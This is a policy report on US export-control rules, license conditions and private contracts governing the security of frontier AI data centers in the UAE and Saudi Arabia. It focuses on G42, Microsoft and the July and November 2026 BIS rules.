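# Security conditions on frontier AI data centers in the Gulf and other countries

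## What are these campuses, and what is the United States trying to prevent?

A frontier AI data center is a site with enough advanced chips to train or run the most capable AI models. American companies have begun building such sites abroad, mainly in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. The US government controls where the chips may go and has allowed their export on condition that the operators guard them, screen staff and customers, and report to Washington. Not all of these conditions are binding today. Some are law, some are terms of a private contract, and some are only promises. A July 2026 rule also lifted the license requirement for the most important buyers in the UAE.

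The largest project is a campus in Abu Dhabi that the presidents of the United States and the UAE unveiled in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) put its planned size at 5 gigawatts on 10 square miles, with a first phase of 1 gigawatt. The industry measures data centers by the electricity they draw, which can be converted to a rough number of chips. Executives told visiting researchers in late 2024 that three data centers under construction for Microsoft in the UAE would draw 30, 30 and 100 megawatts. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, published after that visit by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, equates the three to nearly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the same ratio, 1 gigawatt would run roughly 500,000 to 600,000 of them. Newer chips each draw more power and do far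 more work, so a 1-gigawatt site using them would hold fewer chips but have much more computing power.

### What a site contains

Most advanced AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed for images but which also suit the arithmetic of AI. US export law lists the chips under entry 3A090 and the computers and boards that contain them under 4A090. The campuses also house cooling systems, transformers and generators, and the loss of any of these can take a large cluster offline, as Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out.

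The machines also hold proprietary software, training data and model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without repeating that training.

Companies use these sites to train models, which produces the weights, and to run inference, which uses the weights to answer queries. Inference sites also pose a security risk, because each one needs a working copy of the weights of every model it serves.

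### Why companies build abroad

A large site's first requirement is power on the scale of a small country's grid connection, and developers in parts of the United States wait years to be connected. Permits and environmental reviews add delay. Local opposition has also grown. Some US counties have moratoriums on new data centers, and bills for statewide moratoriums are advancing. Gulf governments offer abundant energy, quick permits and subsidies.

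How badly American companies need this is debatable. Brookings notes that the United States is still one of the fastest places in the world to get power for a new data center, and that developers can avoid waiting for a grid connection by building a power plant next to the site. But Microsoft and other large cloud and AI companies told CSIS that nearly all of them would find the UAE at least as attractive as the United States for gigawatt-scale sites if Washington kept approving chip licenses quickly. These companies wanted the licenses, so their answer is not neutral evidence, but it does show how much the Gulf's appeal depends on Washington's licensing decisions.

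The Gulf is also attractive because its states have oil revenue to invest. They expect that revenue to shrink, and *AI, the Gulf, and the US* (Soliman, 2026) describes their AI spending as a hedge against the decline and a possible new source of power.

Nearby customers are another reason to run models in Abu Dhabi. Inference works better close to its users because data takes time to travel, and nearly half of the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometers of the UAE, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. Training is far less sensitive to distance, so nearby customers are hardly a reason to train models there.

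The Biden administration hoped that access to American chips would draw undecided countries away from Chinese technology, and that license conditions would make them keep their commitments. This strategy depends on China being unable to make the same offer. CSIS judged in early 2025 that China could not yet do so at scale, and Soliman wrote a year later that the Gulf states would still find it slower and harder to reach their goals by working with China.

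### The companies involved

G42, founded in 2018, is the UAE's national AI company and the builder of the Abu Dhabi campus. It once invested in Chinese technology firms, which is partly why American officials attached so many conditions to its chips. Its subsidiary Core42 runs cloud services and AI infrastructure. Khazna, another group company, develops data centers, including Microsoft's in the UAE.

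G42 and Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, launched the investment firm MGX in 2024 and expect it to reach $100 billion in assets. MGX also invests in AI in the United States, where it was one of the first four funders of OpenAI's Stargate Project.

When CSIS wrote, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan chaired G42, headed MGX and served as the UAE's national security adviser. An agreement with G42 is therefore hard to separate from one with the Emirati government.

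Humain is the Saudi counterpart. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman established it in May 2025 as a state-owned company backed by the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. It has developed an Arabic language model and plans gigawatt-scale data centers.

On the American side, Microsoft announced in April 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42. Microsoft wants data centers in the Gulf mainly for inference, to serve customers of its Azure cloud. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the cloud company Oracle are partners in Stargate UAE, a data center on the Abu Dhabi campus that is separate from the American Stargate project. Nvidia designs most of the chips these companies want.

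### How an export license reaches onto foreign soil

The United States exerts control over these campuses through their chips, since it has no police powers in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of commercial goods and dual-use goods, meaning those with both civil and military uses, through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The law behind these regulations, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, covers exports from the United States and, as BIS set out in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), also covers reexports from one foreign country to another and transfers between parties within a foreign country.

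Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's advanced chips, so many never pass through the United States. The EAR cover them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology. BIS kept that rule's worldwide reach for advanced computing when it revised its chip controls in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

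An export license is permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to ship controlled goods. The exporter's application describes the goods, their intended use, and the parties who will receive and use them. If BIS approves the application, the license covers only that transaction. BIS may attach conditions to the license, and *§ 750.7 Issuance of licenses*, a section of BIS's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) that remains in force, requires the exporter to tell the recipients and end users which conditions apply to them.

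Some limits therefore need no special condition. If BIS licenses a company to install chips in one data center for its own cloud service, and the company hands the machines to a different firm, it has gone outside the license even if no condition mentions such a transfer. BIS used to print "stated end use and end user(s) only" on licenses. It generally stopped in December 2014 because the EAR already imposed that limit, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Standard License Condition FAQs* explains. The general rule on scope does not require guards, cameras, customer checks or audits, so BIS has to ask for them or the company has to offer them.

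The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also suspend or revoke a license under its *Part 750*, but revocation does not bring back servers already shipped abroad. BIS's practical leverage comes mostly from the next shipment, which an operator will want as its current chips age. Once a buyer no longer needs a license, BIS loses its easiest opportunity to set terms.

Whether a buyer needs a license depends partly on the country. BIS sorts countries into groups, and a country can belong to several at once. Group A:5 covers close partners, and D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. D:4 covers countries of concern for missile technology rather than AI, but BIS also uses it as one test for whether advanced chips need a license.

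The UAE and Saudi Arabia were both on the missile list, D:4, when CSIS's researchers visited, and an Emirati official complained to them of being "grouped with our crazy neighbors." In July 2026 a BIS rule moved the UAE to A:5, but BIS still enforces the license requirement there for buyers other than the government and the companies it has approved by name. The rule left Saudi Arabia in D:4, so chips for Humain still need a license. A firm headquartered in a D:5 country, such as China, needs a license for advanced chips wherever in the world it takes delivery.

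### The five dangers

"Security" covers several worries in this debate, and treating them as one causes much confusion. Five should be considered separately: diversion of chips, remote access by a barred user, theft of model weights, seizure or pressure by the host state, and physical destruction.

Diversion means moving chips to a place or user that the United States has not authorized. For example, a trading company could order servers for a data center in the Gulf and send them on to a buyer in China. Brookings notes that single GPUs such as the H100 are small enough to smuggle, while the Cerebras WSE-3, another AI chip, is much harder to steal. Location also matters, because the UAE is a hub for sea, air and land freight. BIS keeps an export control officer there to work with local authorities against illicit buyers. In November 2026, BIS named five countries with a higher-than-normal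 risk of diversion (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil), but the UAE was not among them.

A Chinese AI company could use advanced chips without smuggling them by renting thousands in a foreign data center through a subsidiary and training a model on them from Beijing. An inventory check would find no chips missing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warns that models trained or run this way could support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a license to supply advanced chips to any data center that they know will provide a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presented the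 rule as a way to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on physical shipments.

Theft of model weights is a different kind of loss, because the owner keeps its own copy. A technician with high-level server access could copy a model's weights and pass them to a foreign intelligence service, which could then run the model on its own machines. Outside hackers could do the same over a network. Nobody can recall a stolen copy. Chip controls help only indirectly. In January 2025 BIS created an export control entry for the weights of certain advanced models as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, but it never enforced the rule and formally removed the entry in November 2026.

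The host state could also use its power over the site. In a dispute with Washington, for example, it could order the operator to hand over customers' data, or withhold electricity until its demands were met. It could do so legally, since many governments, including close allies of the United States, can compel companies to disclose data or change how they operate. Even without acting, the host would have some influence over American decisions once American companies depended on a site that would take years to replace. Soliman lists bargaining power among the Gulf governments' own reasons for building, which makes this concern plausible.

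Physical destruction was the most hypothetical of the five until this year. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centers in the Middle East. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut power, and water from the fire suppression systems caused further damage. These were ordinary cloud facilities, but a frontier AI site has the same exposed equipment and costs far more to replace.

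A measure against one of these dangers may do nothing against another. A monthly count of chips would reveal diversion, but it would not detect a barred company renting them. Careful screening of customers would address those rentals, but not a technician who copies model weights. Encryption makes stolen weights harder to use but does not help if the host government cuts the power. Even a sincere promise from that government would not stop a drone attack by another country.

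Some measures that reduce one risk can increase another. An operator that keeps a second copy of its weights in another country can recover faster from an air strike, but must protect two copies from theft. American operators and American government customers may make a host state more hesitant to interfere with a site, but they may also make the site a more attractive target. Iran's state media said that the Revolutionary Guards chose the Amazon facility in Bahrain because it supported US military and intelligence operations.

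## Which rules carry the conditions, and which are in force?

The largest buyers in the UAE can now receive advanced AI chips without an export license, so BIS no longer attaches security conditions to their new shipments. The conditions on their earlier shipments have most likely lapsed. The only remaining restrictions are prohibitions on particular uses and users, which BIS extended in November 2026. The US reached this position through several legal instruments, and BIS never enforced the most detailed of them.

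### Case-by-case licenses

In October 2022, BIS began requiring licenses to export advanced AI chips to China. A year later it extended the requirement to most countries in country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

The licensing procedure gives US officials several chances to ask for security measures. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can refer an application to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, which have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. If BIS intends to deny the application, it must tell the applicant what changes, if any, would lead it to reconsider. BIS allows 90 days for the whole process, but that period can pause while the parties negotiate conditions or while a foreign government prepares assurances about how the buyer will use the goods. A license for hardware covers a fixed quantity and normally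 lasts four years.

BIS does not publish licenses, so outsiders know their terms mostly from secondhand accounts. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a law firm analysis, some UAE companies built compliance systems to meet physical security, cybersecurity and anti-diversion requirements in earlier authorizations. This kind of licensing still applies to Saudi Arabia.

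### Advance approval of a data center

Licensing each transaction is slow for an operator that will buy chips for years. In October 2024 BIS created the Data Center Validated End User program (Data Center VEU), which lets it approve an operator and its named sites in advance. Exporters can then ship to those sites without individual licenses. The program is open to operators in any country where advanced chips need a license, except countries in group D:5.

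As BIS set out in the Federal Register (2024), applicants must normally list current and potential customers and describe any dealings with organizations on US sanctions and export blacklists. They must also explain each site's physical and digital security, the rules for staff access, and how much computing power each use requires. The host government must assure Washington that the technology will be used safely and securely. The Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State then review the application together.

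BIS puts the conditions in its approval letter and adapts them to the risk. Its examples include barring people who work for countries of concern, denying those countries computing power above a set threshold, and admitting US inspectors. Approved operators must report to BIS every January and July on their chip inventory, customers, and what the customers use the machines for. Within the country, they may move chips only between their own approved sites.

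The program is voluntary, and operators can still apply for ordinary licenses. BIS expected only about ten applications. The program predates the AI Diffusion Rule, so rescinding that rule does not by itself end the program. But the program offers little to the largest buyers in the UAE, because they no longer need a license.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and its caps

In its final days, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It extended the license requirement for the most powerful chips to the whole world, with exceptions for close allies and small quantities. It also split Data Center VEU into two types. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, companies from the United States and certain allied countries could obtain a "universal" authorization to build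 almost anywhere, while other companies could obtain a "national" one for specified locations.

Under the universal authorization, an operator could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the United States and its close allies, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. An American operator also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States.

The 7% cap would have seriously constrained American operators in Abu Dhabi. An operator with the equivalent of one million H100s could have placed 70,000 of them in the UAE. A single operator would have needed more than seven million worldwide to run the campus's whole 1-gigawatt first phase, which has room for at least 500,000. Unlike guards and audits, which can make a site safer, caps would have limited how much an American company stood to lose if a host government seized one.

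The rule also added the 2025 VEU guidelines (Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the EAR), which set detailed requirements for tracking chips, screening staff and customers, and protecting model weights. BIS gave companies 120 days to comply with most of the rule and a year to comply with three paragraphs of the guidelines.

On May 13, 2025, before either deadline and two days before the main one, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply it. The caps and the guidelines stayed in the regulations, but BIS did not enforce them.

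### From non-enforcement to rescission

That arrangement lasted 18 months and caused legal trouble. In November 2025, according to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the May 2025 announcement was a "rule." The GAO decided in 2026 that BIS had not given Congress and the GAO the notice required before it could carry out its non-enforcement policy. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) explained that this defect did not affect license requirements older than the Diffusion Rule.

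Exporters were unsure whether one of those older requirements still applied. Since November 2023, advanced chips going to companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau had needed a license, wherever the companies took delivery. For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule had folded this requirement into the worldwide one that BIS then declined to enforce. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, confirmed that exporters still needed these licenses. It also allowed "bona fide" data center operators, until further notice, to keep using and servicing the chips they had. BIS did not define the term, as Baker McKenzie pointed out.

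BIS had promised a replacement for the Diffusion Rule. In February 2026 it sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review, according to the Chemical Facility Security News blog post *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). But on July 14, Kessler told Congress that the administration no longer intended to replace the Diffusion Rule and would concentrate on new rules, Morgan Lewis reported. On November 19, BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule's regulations and introduced the narrower controls on remote access and on five countries with a high risk of diversion.

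As a result, the 2025 VEU guidelines are most likely no longer in the EAR. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the rescission covered the worldwide license requirement and "other regulatory changes" made by the Diffusion Rule, and the November rule amends Part 748, which contained the guidelines. Some doubt remains because Morrison Foerster wrote that BIS removed "most" of the Diffusion Rule, and its examples did not include the guidelines. The guidelines are still useful as a description of the security BIS once wanted at overseas sites, but operators currently have no legal duty to follow them.

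### The UAE rule of July 2026

BIS gave the UAE separate treatment while the Diffusion Rule was still in the regulations. Its UAE rule took effect on July 10, 2026, and implements a May 2025 agreement on AI cooperation between the United States and the UAE.

Besides moving the UAE from D:4 to A:5, BIS removed it from D:3, which covers chemical and biological weapons concerns. These changes alone would have allowed nearly all chip exports to the country without a license, because BIS was enforcing the destination-based license requirement only for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. BIS therefore kept the requirement for the UAE through a special provision and exempted recipients on a new approved-entity list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the EAR. The party receiving the chips and every end user must qualify, so shipments to a listed company still need a license if an unlisted company will be an end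 user.

The legal basis for still requiring licenses for unlisted buyers is less secure than it looks. The law firm Covington (2026) explained that, for the most powerful chips, BIS relied on the Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement, which was still in the regulations in July. BIS rescinded it in November. Unlisted buyers most likely still need a license, because BIS mentioned no relaxation for the UAE in its summary of the November rule, and an unannounced one would be odd in a rule that mostly tightens controls. For less powerful advanced chips, BIS had already named the UAE in the license requirement.

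The approved-entity list, which BIS published in the Federal Register, has three classes of recipient:

- UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces. State-owned corporations, contractors and grantees do not qualify through them.
- G42 and Core42, until April 6, 2027.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, together with their subsidiaries.

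BIS extended the American companies' approvals to all of their subsidiaries, but it did not do so for G42. Khazna, the G42 company that develops data centers, therefore cannot assume that it may receive chips without a license.

The government agencies and the American companies may also receive many other controlled goods under a license exception called Strategic Trade Authorization. BIS gave thermal imaging cameras for data centers as an example. Exporters who use this exception have to meet certification, notification and record-keeping conditions. Those conditions do not apply to the chips, because BIS requires no license for them and they are not exported under the exception. The rule also does not require an approved recipient to guard its chips, vet its staff, admit inspectors or file regular reports.

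Other companies in the UAE can ask BIS to add them to the list. The secretary of commerce must decide within 30 days, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser, and BIS then has five days to tell the applicant. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which can review any license application, have no stated role in these decisions. BIS intends to consider US national security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's record and ability to comply. But Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026) noted that the rule does not specify what information a request must contain. The Data Center VEU program is much stricter because it requires a detailed security plan from every applicant.

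MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment firm, is not on the list. BIS said it "intends to favorably review" license applications involving MGX for chips and servers in the UAE. Morgan Lewis concluded that each transaction still needs its own review. BIS can therefore still attach security conditions to chips for MGX, though it has given up that opportunity with G42 for now.

G42 and Core42 have only a temporary approval, which expires automatically under the list on April 6, 2027, unless BIS issues a notice before then. BIS wrote in its introduction to the rule that the two companies will have to apply for approval if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by that date, but it did not define a US company. The list contains no exception for a company that becomes American, so even a restructured G42 may need a notice from BIS to keep its approval.

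The deadline in the published rule is April 6, which is 270 days after the rule took effect. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, by the lawyers Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026), incorrectly gives it as April 10, possibly because that is 270 days after the rule was published.

### Do the old license conditions still apply?

Before July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licensed chips for the UAE subject to security conditions, and those chips are still running. Under section 750.7(i) of the EAR, once the goods can be exported without a license, exporters who shipped them and foreign recipients who agreed to the conditions "are no longer bound by these conditions," according to BIS. Neither the July rule nor the November rule amended Part 750, and the July rule has no clause preserving earlier conditions. On a plain reading, the conditions on chips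 that G42, Core42 and the eight American companies had already received in the UAE lapsed on July 10.

BIS has interpreted § 750.7(i) broadly before. An answer in its *SNAP-R FAQs* applies the section to goods shipped to validated end users and confirms that the conditions no longer govern even the "ongoing use" of those goods. That answer concerns goods that BIS frees from license requirements by changing the Commerce Control List, its catalog of controlled items, whereas the UAE exemption depends on who receives the goods. BIS could argue that § 750.7(i) applies only when an item needs no license for any buyer in the country. The section's text contains no such limit, but neither the July rule nor the FAQ rules the argument out.

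Even if the conditions have lapsed, the chips remain subject to the EAR. G42 would need a license to transfer them to an unlisted company in the UAE, assuming the requirement for such companies survived the November rule. BIS can still punish a breach that occurred before July 10. If an unlisted company is among the end users of a licensed group of servers, the exemption does not cover those servers and their conditions continue. Section 750.7(i) ends only license conditions, not private contracts such as the one between Microsoft and G42.

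If G42 loses its approval at its April 2027 deadline, nothing in § 750.7(i) revives the old conditions. BIS could set terms for later shipments, but any chips G42 received in the preceding nine months would have arrived without license conditions.

### What Part 744 still forbids

Part 744 of the EAR contains license requirements that depend on how goods will be used or who will use them, regardless of destination. BIS specified in the July rule that being on the approved-entity list "does not overcome" these requirements, so they apply to Microsoft and G42 as much as to an unlisted company.

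Some of these requirements concern weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. On the day it abandoned the Diffusion Rule, BIS warned that training an AI model for a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau could fall under them. As Covington explained, suppliers of advanced chips may need a license if they know the model will serve such a purpose. Americans who support the training may need one too. Part 744 also includes the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organizations that need a license to receive controlled goods. Transferring chips to a Chinese-headquartered company requires a license everywhere, even for approved recipients in the UAE.

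The newest restriction is § 744.24, the November 2026 control on remote access. Morrison Foerster puts the rule's threshold for "significant" computing at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. The first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus could hold more than 600 times that number. Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work across several sites that function as one network.

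The restriction also applies after delivery, so an operator that bought chips lawfully would need its own license if it later began renting more than the threshold amount to a Chinese company. Operators that were already doing this before November 19 have until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions." BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that online retailers and social media companies use. The rule is interim, and BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

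Many of these restrictions depend on what a company knows. The EAR count awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a company cannot safely ignore warning signs. The November rule also requires data centers to investigate who owns and controls their customers. But Part 744 does not require guards, background checks on technicians or encryption of model weights. So for approved buyers in the UAE, export law still addresses diversion and remote access, but protection against weight theft, pressure from the host state and physical attack depends mainly on contracts and company promises.

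### Status of each instrument in December 2026

| Instrument | Main conditions | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case export licenses | BIS sets them for each license; earlier UAE authorizations included physical security, cybersecurity and anti-diversion measures | In force for Saudi Arabia; most likely in force for MGX and other unlisted UAE buyers |
| License conditions on chips that approved UAE buyers received before July 10, 2026 | As above | Most likely lapsed on July 10, 2026 |
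| Data Center VEU program (October 2024) | Security plan, host-government assurances, inspections, reports twice a year | Not ended by the Diffusion Rule's rescission; binds only operators that BIS approves under it |
| AI Diffusion Rule caps (January 2025) | At most 25% of computing power outside the US and close allies and 7% in any one other country; US companies keep at least 50% at home | Never enforced; rescinded in November 2026 |
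| 2025 VEU guidelines | Detailed rules on chips, staff, customers and model weights | Never enforced; most likely removed in November 2026 |
| BIS guidance of May 31, 2026 | License for advanced chips to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, wherever they take delivery | Requirement in force |
| UAE rule and approved-entity list (July 2026) | No security measures required of approved recipients | In force; approval of G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS acts or, according to the rule's introduction, they become US companies |
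| Older Part 744 controls | License for weapons and military-intelligence uses and for organizations on the Entity List | In force, including for approved UAE recipients |
| § 744.24 on remote access (November 2026) | License to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau; checks on customers' ownership | In force as an interim rule |

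## What did Microsoft and G42 agree to?

Microsoft and G42 signed a private security contract in April 2024, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati company. They named it the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement (IGAA), although both parties are companies. It is most likely still in force, and it has mattered more since July 2026, when BIS stopped requiring licenses to ship advanced chips to either company in the UAE. The companies have not published the text, so outsiders know only which topics it covers and a few of its terms.

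### Why Washington distrusted G42

In January 2024 Representative Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Department to consider adding G42 to the Entity List, the US export blacklist. The committee's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024) alleged that G42 had extensive business relationships with Chinese military companies, state-owned firms and intelligence services.

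Gallagher wrote that G42 had active relationships with Huawei, the Chinese telecom equipment maker, and with the Beijing Genomics Institute, Space War reported. BIS had put subsidiaries of the institute on the Entity List in March 2023. Gallagher also asked Commerce to consider 13 of G42's subsidiaries and affiliates, and linked five of them to DarkMatter, an Emirati cyberintelligence company. He singled out G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, for ties to a network of Emirati and Chinese companies that develop dual-use technology. Microsoft was already doing business with G42, and Gallagher feared that G42 would pass American technology to affiliates in China.

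G42 had denied similar allegations in *The New York Times*. It said that since 2022 it had aligned itself with its American partners and avoided Chinese companies, according to Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi AI Firm G42 to Pare Back China Presence* (2024). The committee based its allegations on documents it had reviewed. G42 later promised to remove Huawei hardware from its systems, which confirms it had used some. These ties gave G42 an opportunity to pass American technology to China, but they are not evidence that it did.

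### What G42 gave up

G42 made its main concessions before Microsoft invested. In 2023 it reached a secret deal with the Biden administration to turn away from China, as Bloomberg (2024) reported. It also promised to remove Huawei hardware, according to Axios' *Scoop*. In February 2024 Xiao said that G42 had already divested all its Chinese investments and no longer needed a physical presence in China.

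The divestment was less complete than it sounded. In July 2024, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Abu Dhabi firm Lunate had taken over management of G42's China fund, which held stakes in units of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the online retailer JD.com. Lunate belongs to a conglomerate chaired by Sheikh Tahnoun, who also chairs G42. His private investment firm, Royal Group, owns most of the conglomerate and is G42's parent company.

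Neither side has published the terms that would show whether G42 broke its promise. Moving the fund took the Chinese stakes off G42's books and gave its managers less reason to deal with Chinese companies, but it did not reduce the Chinese interests of the person who controls G42. Pentagon officials doubted that G42 would separate from China entirely.

G42 also agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. This was good business for Microsoft and put an American company in charge of infrastructure that G42 might otherwise have bought from a Chinese supplier.

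### The contract between the companies

Microsoft received a minority stake in G42 and a board seat for Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. The two companies wrote the IGAA in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments. It requires each company to give security assurances to its home government, but in May 2024 the two governments had no direct agreement on transfers of sensitive technology, according to *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad*, a Reuters report published by Free Malaysia Today. The governments reached an agreement on AI cooperation a year later.

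Microsoft wrote in November 2025 that the IGAA ensures both companies "meet or exceed U.S. standards" in several areas:

- cybersecurity and physical security
- export controls and technology transfer
- data protection and responsible AI
- "know your customer" checks, which establish who is using a service

That promise is hard to assess because the United States had no binding standard in some of these areas. When the companies signed the IGAA, for example, US regulators had proposed a rule on customer checks but had not enacted it.

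Microsoft executives told Reuters that G42 must find out who is using Microsoft's technology, must not let Chinese firms train AI models with it, and must comply with US regulations as they change. The executives said the companies might take the technology to other countries, such as Turkey and Egypt, and they had already announced a joint project in Kenya. The companies have not disclosed how they guard the sites, how they vet staff, or what counts as a breach.

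Microsoft also has not said who audits the arrangement or whether anyone outside the two companies checks the results. It said it had built "a strong compliance infrastructure" based on industry best practices and auditing standards. Without a published audit, the public must rely on Microsoft's assurance that G42 complies.

Microsoft told Reuters that it could enforce the contract through arbitration in London, without going through the Emirati legal system. It said it could impose financial penalties on G42 and seize the company's assets in many countries. This is an advantage over a contract that only courts in Abu Dhabi could enforce, because the chairman of G42 was also the UAE's national security adviser.

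But Microsoft has reasons to avoid a dispute. It owns part of G42, sells it cloud services and relies on G42's subsidiary Khazna for data centers. In 2025 Microsoft and Khazna were working to add 200 megawatts of capacity, according to Nukta. A large penalty would therefore hurt Microsoft's business, although a serious leak of American technology could hurt it more. The US government has no known right to bring a claim under the contract. If Microsoft overlooked a breach, the government would have to respond through export controls, for example by removing G42 from the approved-entity list.

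### The second phase and Congress's objections

Smith told Reuters in May 2024 that the deal could progress to a second phase, in which Microsoft would export model weights as well as chips. The second phase had no firm timetable, and the companies had not settled how to protect the weights. Nobody could yet encrypt weights while a model was running, and Smith thought promising methods were at least a year away. One alternative was to keep the chips and weights in a "vault within a vault," a physically separate part of the data center with restricted access.

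The second phase alarmed some members of Congress, partly because no US regulation then restricted the export of AI models. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the executive branch had not given Congress a comprehensive briefing and doubted that the safeguards would stop Chinese espionage. The Japan Times (2024) reported that in July, McCaul and John Moolenaar, who led the House committee on China, asked the White House for a briefing before the second phase began. They also wanted the National Intelligence Council, which prepares assessments for the US intelligence community, to examine G42's ties to the Chinese Communist Party and military, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

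Neither committee opposed the partnership outright. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Summary of Select Committee Inquiry into Microsoft/G42 Partnership* (2024) called the deal potentially "very positive for America" but warned that it could give China a back door to US technology. The committee wanted the deal to wait for the intelligence assessment and for review by Congress and the executive branch.

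Microsoft later said that it had consulted members and staff of both parties while drafting the IGAA and had changed the agreement in response. That is consistent with McCaul's complaint, which was about the executive branch. But Microsoft was trying to win approval for its own deal, so its consultations cannot replace an intelligence assessment.

Some model weights have most likely reached the UAE since then. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it was using its chips there to provide models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, which requires copies of the weights on site. These copies would be on machines that Microsoft runs. Microsoft did not mention giving copies to G42, which would be a much larger step because G42 could then run the models without Microsoft.

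### The export licenses of 2024 and 2025

The IGAA did not remove the need for export licenses, and worries about China delayed them. In September 2024 BIS approved the export of advanced chips to a data center that Microsoft operates in the UAE, according to unnamed sources who spoke to Axios. They said the license had three conditions:

- Microsoft had to keep out personnel from arms-embargoed (D:5) countries and anyone on the Entity List.
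- It also had to keep out people under US Treasury sanctions.
- Nobody could use the site or its chips to train models for people from D:5 countries.

Two sources described the limits on personnel and training, and a third described the limit on people under sanctions. Microsoft and the Commerce Department declined to comment. Microsoft has since confirmed that its licenses from the Biden administration carried "strong cybersecurity, national security, and other technology conditions," but it has not published those conditions.

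For China, the access limit reportedly covered the Chinese government, people physically in China, and staff of any organization headquartered there. Since it covered people in China, it probably applied to remote access as well as physical entry. It is less clear how it applied to a Chinese citizen who lived in Abu Dhabi and worked for an Emirati company. The sources mentioned only training, so it is unclear whether a Chinese company could have used the chips for inference. These conditions most likely lapsed in July 2026, along with those on Microsoft's other chips in the UAE.

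By November 2025 Microsoft had used its earlier licenses to install a mix of Nvidia A100 AI chips and newer H100s and H200s in the UAE, together equivalent to 21,500 A100s. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved licenses for the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, in the form of Nvidia's much more powerful GB300s. Microsoft said that these licenses required "updated and stringent technology safeguards" but did not describe the safeguards.

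Adding 60,400 A100-equivalents to the existing 21,500 would bring Microsoft's total in the UAE to 81,900. That would nearly quadruple its computing power there, although Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025) described the new chips as nearly tripling it. Microsoft has not explained how it calculates A100-equivalents. An H100 counts as about three A100s by the performance measure in US export rules, so the total would equal roughly 26,000 H100s, or about 5% of what the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus could hold.

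The licenses gave BIS considerable leverage over Microsoft. Smith told Semafor that the company was about to run out of computing capacity in the UAE when the approvals came. G42 was still waiting for its own licenses in November 2025, 19 months after it signed the IGAA. That agreement may have helped Microsoft win approval, but it had not been enough to satisfy the US government about G42.

### The partnership in 2026

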